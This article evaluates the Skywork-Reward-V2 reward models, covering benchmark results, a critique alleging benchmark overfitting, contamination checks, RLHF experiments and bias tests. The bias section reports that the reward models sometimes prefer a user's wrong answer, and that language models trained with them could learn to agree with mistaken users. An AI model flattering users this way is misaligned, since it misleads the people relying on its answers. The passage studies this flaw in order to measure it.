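The V2 models have the same design as the 2024 ones and were trained with only the Bradley-Terry loss. The team built them on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and stopped at 8 billion parameters because larger reward models cost more to train and are harder to use in RLHF. The final runs used batches of 10,240 pairs, which saved about 35% of the computation without affecting the scores. At that batch size, one pass over 26 million pairs takes about 2,500 updates, only twice as many as the first generation needed.

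The average in the last column covers all seven benchmarks:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Earlier models* | | | | | |
| Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 70.2 |
| Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 73.5 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
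| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 76.4 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (26M model) | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-40M (40M model) | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

The fairest comparison between the generations is between the 8B V2 model trained on 26 million pairs and the earlier 8B v0.2 model, because Skywork built both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The V2 model scored 3.3 points higher on RewardBench, where there was little room to improve, 17.1 points higher on JudgeBench, 20.7 on RM-Bench and 20.9 on PPE Correctness.

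The improvement on RM-Bench is largest where the wrong response has the more attractive style. On those pairs, the 27B v0.2 model was right only 42.1% of the time, worse than guessing. The 26M model scored 86.5% and the 40M model 93.5%. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether a response follows precise instructions, those two models scored 66.2 and 67.8. The best earlier model in the comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, scored 55.3.

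The smaller models' scores are more uneven across benchmarks. The 0.6B model comes within a point of the old 27B model on average, but it is 9 points behind on RewardBench and 14 behind on RewardBench 2. It makes up the difference mainly on PPE Correctness and RMB. It is particularly weak on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where questions have several correct answers. It scores 34.0 there, while the 27B model scores 81.8. The 1.7B model beats the 70B INF-ORM on every benchmark except the two versions of RewardBench.

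The team also compared some of the models with human judgments on a private test set. The 26M model matched the human judgments 81.2% of the time, the 4B model 75.6% and GPT-4o 74.3%. The 1.7B model matched them 71.0% of the time, less often than GPT-4o, although it outscored GPT-4o on most of the public benchmarks that had results for both.

### Where other systems scored higher

The 40M model beat the existing discriminative reward models in Liu and colleagues' comparison on every benchmark, but some general language models did better as judges. When they announced the models, Liu and colleagues wrote more broadly that the 40M model beat all existing reward models on every benchmark.

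On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its high-effort setting, and the 40M model scored 83.4. The reward model was ahead on knowledge questions (79.9 against 67.5) and slightly ahead on mathematics, but behind on reasoning (78.6 against 89.8) and coding (85.7 against 100). The overall ranking depends on how the categories are weighted. Liu and colleagues weighted all four equally, but JudgeBench's official method weights every pair equally, and 154 of its 350 pairs are knowledge questions. With that method, Zhilin Wang measured 82% for the 40M model in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, just above the 80.9% that the leaderboard lists for o3-mini.

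The team also tested all the language models that had labelled data for the pipeline together as a single judge. This combined judge averaged 86.0, above the 26M model and below the 40M model. It beat the 40M model on the two benchmarks whose questions have known answers, scoring 87.8 to 83.4 on JudgeBench and 89.6 to 87.2 on PPE Correctness, but trailed it on the other five. Overall, the 40M model, which has 8B parameters and scores a response in a single pass, roughly matched a group of much larger models, some of which could search the web.

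The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 is another exception. The 40M model scored 83.9 there, below INF-ORM (86.2) and the generative reward model LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (90.6).

A year after their release, the V2 models were still among the strongest. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) describes a judging system built on Qwen3.5-27B. The system averaged 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 85.6 for the 26M model. The 40M model's reported scores on the same benchmarks average 88.6.

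## What the V2 scores do and do not show

### What RewardBench missed

RewardBench scores were a poor predictor of how the 2024 models would do on other tests. The 27B v0.2 model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, but its accuracy on RM-Bench depended heavily on style. It ranked 88.9% of pairs correctly when the correct response was longer or better formatted, 71.9% when the styles matched, and 42.1%, below chance, when the wrong response was longer or better formatted.

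QRM-Gemma-2-27B, another developer's variant with a different training method, scored 94.4 on RewardBench. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, it scored only 52.3 on PPE Preference, where guessing gives 50, and 53.4 on RMB. Skywork's own 27B model scored 63.6 on PPE Preference and 69.4 on RMB.

The weakness on RM-Bench came largely from the training data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on v0.2 five times, and Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on the V2 data:

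| Training data for Gemma-2-9B | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v0.2 (average of five runs) | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| V2 data | 86.1 | 78.1 |

On the hard RM-Bench pairs, the v0.2 runs averaged 42.4, almost the same as Skywork's 27B model. The 19-point gain is too large to be chance, since the five runs typically varied by less than a point, though the two teams used different training settings. The gain on RewardBench 2 is small enough to be noise. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, rose from 71.8 to 84.1 on that benchmark between v0.2 and the 26M model. The V2 data made both base models much less sensitive to style, but only Llama clearly improved on RewardBench 2.

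The size of Llama's gain on RM-Bench is uncertain because Liu and colleagues list two averages for the 8B v0.2 model, 72.1 and 64.7. Only 64.7 matches their results for the easy, normal and hard pairs. The 26M model scores 92.8, so the gain is either 20.7 or 28.1 points.

### Zhilin Wang's critique

Zhilin Wang, from the rival NVIDIA team, published *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* within weeks of the V2 release. Wang first thought reward modelling might be a solved problem, but then found several reasons to doubt it. Skywork had published its 80,000 pairs in 2024 but had not published the V2 data, and the V2 paper did not test whether the models were useful in RLHF.

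The gains also seemed too uniform. By Wang's count, the 40M model raised the best result on RMB from 74% to 89% and on RM-Bench from 86% to 96%. It also gained 2.7 points on RewardBench, where scores were already above 95. Among earlier models, scores on PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 were almost uncorrelated (0.03), but the 40M model did very well on both. JudgeBench surprised Wang most, because its questions need careful reasoning and the Skywork model scores each response in a single pass, whereas o3-mini generates thousands of tokens before it gives a verdict.

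The low correlation is weak evidence of a problem, because most of the earlier models were trained on similar data and better data could improve both kinds of judgment. The RMB result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 supplied the benchmark's labels, and human annotators disagreed with about a quarter of those they checked. The 40M model picked GPT-4's preferred response from longer lists 86.4% of the time, even though this is harder than choosing between two responses. Annotators make mistakes too, but part of this score probably reflects GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

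Zhilin Wang also suspected that Llama-3.1-8B's training data might have included benchmark material before Skywork trained the model. That would explain why it outscored Qwen3-8B after training on the same preference data, by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Wang cited larger gaps of 13.4 and 10 points, but used scores from the 40M Llama model, which was trained on 14 million additional pairs.

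These gaps are still large, and Llama models have no such advantage at smaller sizes. Llama-3.2-3B averages 77.1 over the seven benchmarks and Qwen3-4B 77.8, while Llama-3.1-8B averages 85.7, Gemma-2-9B 82.8 and Qwen3-8B 79.3. Contamination of Llama-3.1-8B would fit this pattern, but the data may instead suit that base model best. The team built a preliminary V2 reward model on Llama-3.1-8B, and its pipeline searched for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong.

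### The JudgeBench test

Without the training data, Zhilin Wang looked for signs of overfitting in the models themselves. JudgeBench's 154 multiple-choice knowledge questions end by telling the language model to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still gave its answer elsewhere, so a reward model that judged the content should have scored about the same.

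| Reward model | Original | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40M model | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| 26M model | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 8B, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 8B, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M model got 21 fewer questions right after the edit, while each of the others got seven to nine fewer. This is good evidence that the 40M model relied on the template more than the others did. The most likely cause is the 14 million reversed pairs, which are the main difference between its training and the 26M model's. The 40M model went from leading the 26M model to trailing it by 3.2 points, but that is a gap of only five questions, too few to show that it is the worse model.

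The result does not prove that Skywork trained on JudgeBench. Training on other questions with the same template could have had the same effect. A moderate drop can also occur without any exposure to the benchmark. Skywork released v0.1 in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared, and that model lost 5.5 points. The repeated letters may simply make a response's answer easier to identify. Wang called the test imperfect and said only that the 40M model had "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data.

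Much of the improvement over the first generation also remained on the edited questions. The 26M model led the 8B v0.2 model by 15.0 points on the original questions and by 16.2 on the edited ones. The 40M model's lead fell from 20.8 points to 13.0.

### Skywork's checks for contamination

A later version of the V2 paper describes two checks for benchmark contamination. In the first, Liu and colleagues removed every pair whose opening prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, using the script that found the overlap in v0.1. About 23% of the flagged pairs were false alarms. In the second, they searched for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and responses, and used a large Qwen3 model to separate real copies from common phrases. They report that none of the newly flagged pairs was real contamination. The Qwen3 model came out in late July 2025, after the V2 reward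 models, so the second check could only audit data the team had already used.

The wider search addresses part of Wang's critique. Wang had pointed out that a multiple-choice question with shuffled options could get past a filter, but the question itself would usually still share five consecutive words with the original. A thorough paraphrase or a translation might not share them. As with v0.2, filtering the preference data also cannot undo anything the base model had already learned.

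Developers can also fit a benchmark without copying anything from it. *Patterning in Practice* does this openly to reduce style bias. Its method estimates how each v0.2 training pair affects the reward model's losses on RM-Bench, then gives helpful pairs more weight and harmful pairs less, reversing the labels of about 5% of them. This raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell by 14.0 points, so the overall RM-Bench score barely changed. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4 points.

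There is no evidence that Skywork used such a method, and V2's gains look different, since the 26M model scores 97.0 on the easy pairs and 86.5 on the hard ones. But the team followed benchmark scores during development. It advises other developers to monitor those scores as they add data, and to stop when another million pairs improves them too little, for example by less than 0.3 points. This is common practice, but it makes the benchmarks less independent as a final test.

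RewardBench 2 provides the best evidence that leaked questions do not explain V2's results. Most of its prompts were new, and it came out in June 2025, a month before V2 and after most of the nine months of human labelling. The 26M model scored 84.1 on it, compared with 76.7 for the best earlier discriminative model in Skywork's comparison.

Outsiders could settle more of this if they had the data. In July 2025, Zhilin Wang reported that Skywork had no plans to release it. The later version of the paper describes licence and attribution files for the dataset and says its sources allow redistribution, which suggests Skywork was preparing to release it. But Liu and colleagues list only the models as released.

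### Results in RLHF

The later version also adds the RLHF experiment that Wang had found missing. Liu and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with each of four Skywork reward models. They averaged the results over four chat benchmarks (two versions of ArenaHard, MT-Bench and WildBench), which normally use a language model as grader.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven reward benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B after RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B after RLHF |
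|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 70.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 71.6 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| 26M model | 96.4 | 85.7 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

For both language models, the results follow the order of the seven-benchmark average. RewardBench alone would have ranked the 27B model above the V2 4B model, which is about a seventh of its size and gave better results. The choice of reward model also mattered in practice. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower after RLHF with the 8B v0.2 model than after supervised fine-tuning (33.2), a simpler method that trains a model to imitate example answers. With the 26M model, Llama scored slightly higher on average than Meta's official Instruct version (40.9 against 40.2), but lower on the first version of ArenaHard (20.8 against 24.9).

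This is better evidence of usefulness than another reward benchmark would be, but the setup favours V2. The team took the training prompts from its own preference data, so the V2 reward models had probably already learned from comparisons of answers to many of them. The experiment also includes no reward models from other developers, and the paper gives one result per combination, without showing how much results would vary between runs. The 40M model, which has the highest benchmark scores and the most doubtful JudgeBench result, is not in the experiment.

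### Biases outside the main benchmarks

Independent researchers have since tested the V2 models for faults that the seven benchmarks largely miss. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined three V2 models, an 8B reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates ChatGPT.

One experiment measured whether a reward model gives in to the user. The researchers chose questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt:

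| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26M model | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| V2 Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The V2 models favored the user's wrong answer less often than the other two, but even the best V2 model did so on almost a quarter of the questions it otherwise judged correctly. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to agree with mistaken users in some cases. The 26M model also rejected the correct answer about 11% of the time when the user had suggested it, so some of the errors may come from the changed prompt rather than a bias toward agreement.

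Fein and colleagues also found that all five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, which could encourage overconfidence.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. DeBERTa favoured the padded answers. Several of the newer models favoured shorter answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, perhaps because their developers had worked to remove the usual bias towards length. The practical effect seems small. Correcting for length raised average accuracy only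 from 62.1% to 62.8% when the five models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to such problems.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tests social bias in the 2024 8B v0.2 model, so its results may not hold for V2. That model preferred safe responses to unsafe ones 92.2% of the time, and actions that follow a social norm to actions that break it 91.3% of the time. On StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text, it looked neutral overall because opposite biases offset each other. It chose the stereotype in about 64% of gender pairs and 58% of profession pairs, but the anti-stereotype in about 57% of race pairs.

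On WinoGender, where paired sentences differ only in a pronoun, the same model scored the male version higher in about 73% of cases. That fell to about 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion, so the size of the bias depends partly on the wording of the test. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to do better on the safety and ethics tests but did not tend to show less gender bias.

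### Proposals for better evaluation

RewardBench 2 improves on its predecessor by using new prompts. Liu and colleagues also note that its scores correlate better than those of earlier benchmarks with results in both best-of-N sampling and RLHF. Fein and colleagues (2026) describe the 26M model as the leader on its public ranking, about 5 points ahead of fifth place. New prompts take work to collect, and they protect a benchmark only for a time. The RewardBench 2 test data are public too, so they can end up in the training data of any later model.

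Developers cannot tell from even an uncontaminated score which reward model suits the language model they want to train. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF works better when the two share a base model. Skywork's results show that a shared base is not enough, since the 8B v0.2 model shares one with Llama-3.1-8B and gave it the worst result of the four.

Zhilin Wang proposed that leaderboards label each model as open-source (with public training data), open-weight or closed. RewardBench's contamination flag inadvertently favored developers who kept their training data secret, because they could avoid being flagged. Wang compared the situation to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and honest sellers eventually leave. Labels would take little effort and would give developers some credit for openness, but they would not show whether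 a particular score was inflated.

Wang also proposed keeping some test sets hidden, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboards. This would make it much harder to train on the questions or choose data to fit them. But outside researchers could no longer check the labels or run experiments such as Wang's edit of the JudgeBench questions. Developers would also have to trust whoever ran the tests.

The most direct test would be to train the same language model with every reward model and compare the results. Wang considered this very expensive, since each reward model would need its own training run, and several to measure the effect of chance. Using a single language model would also favour reward models that share its base, so a fair test would need several language models.
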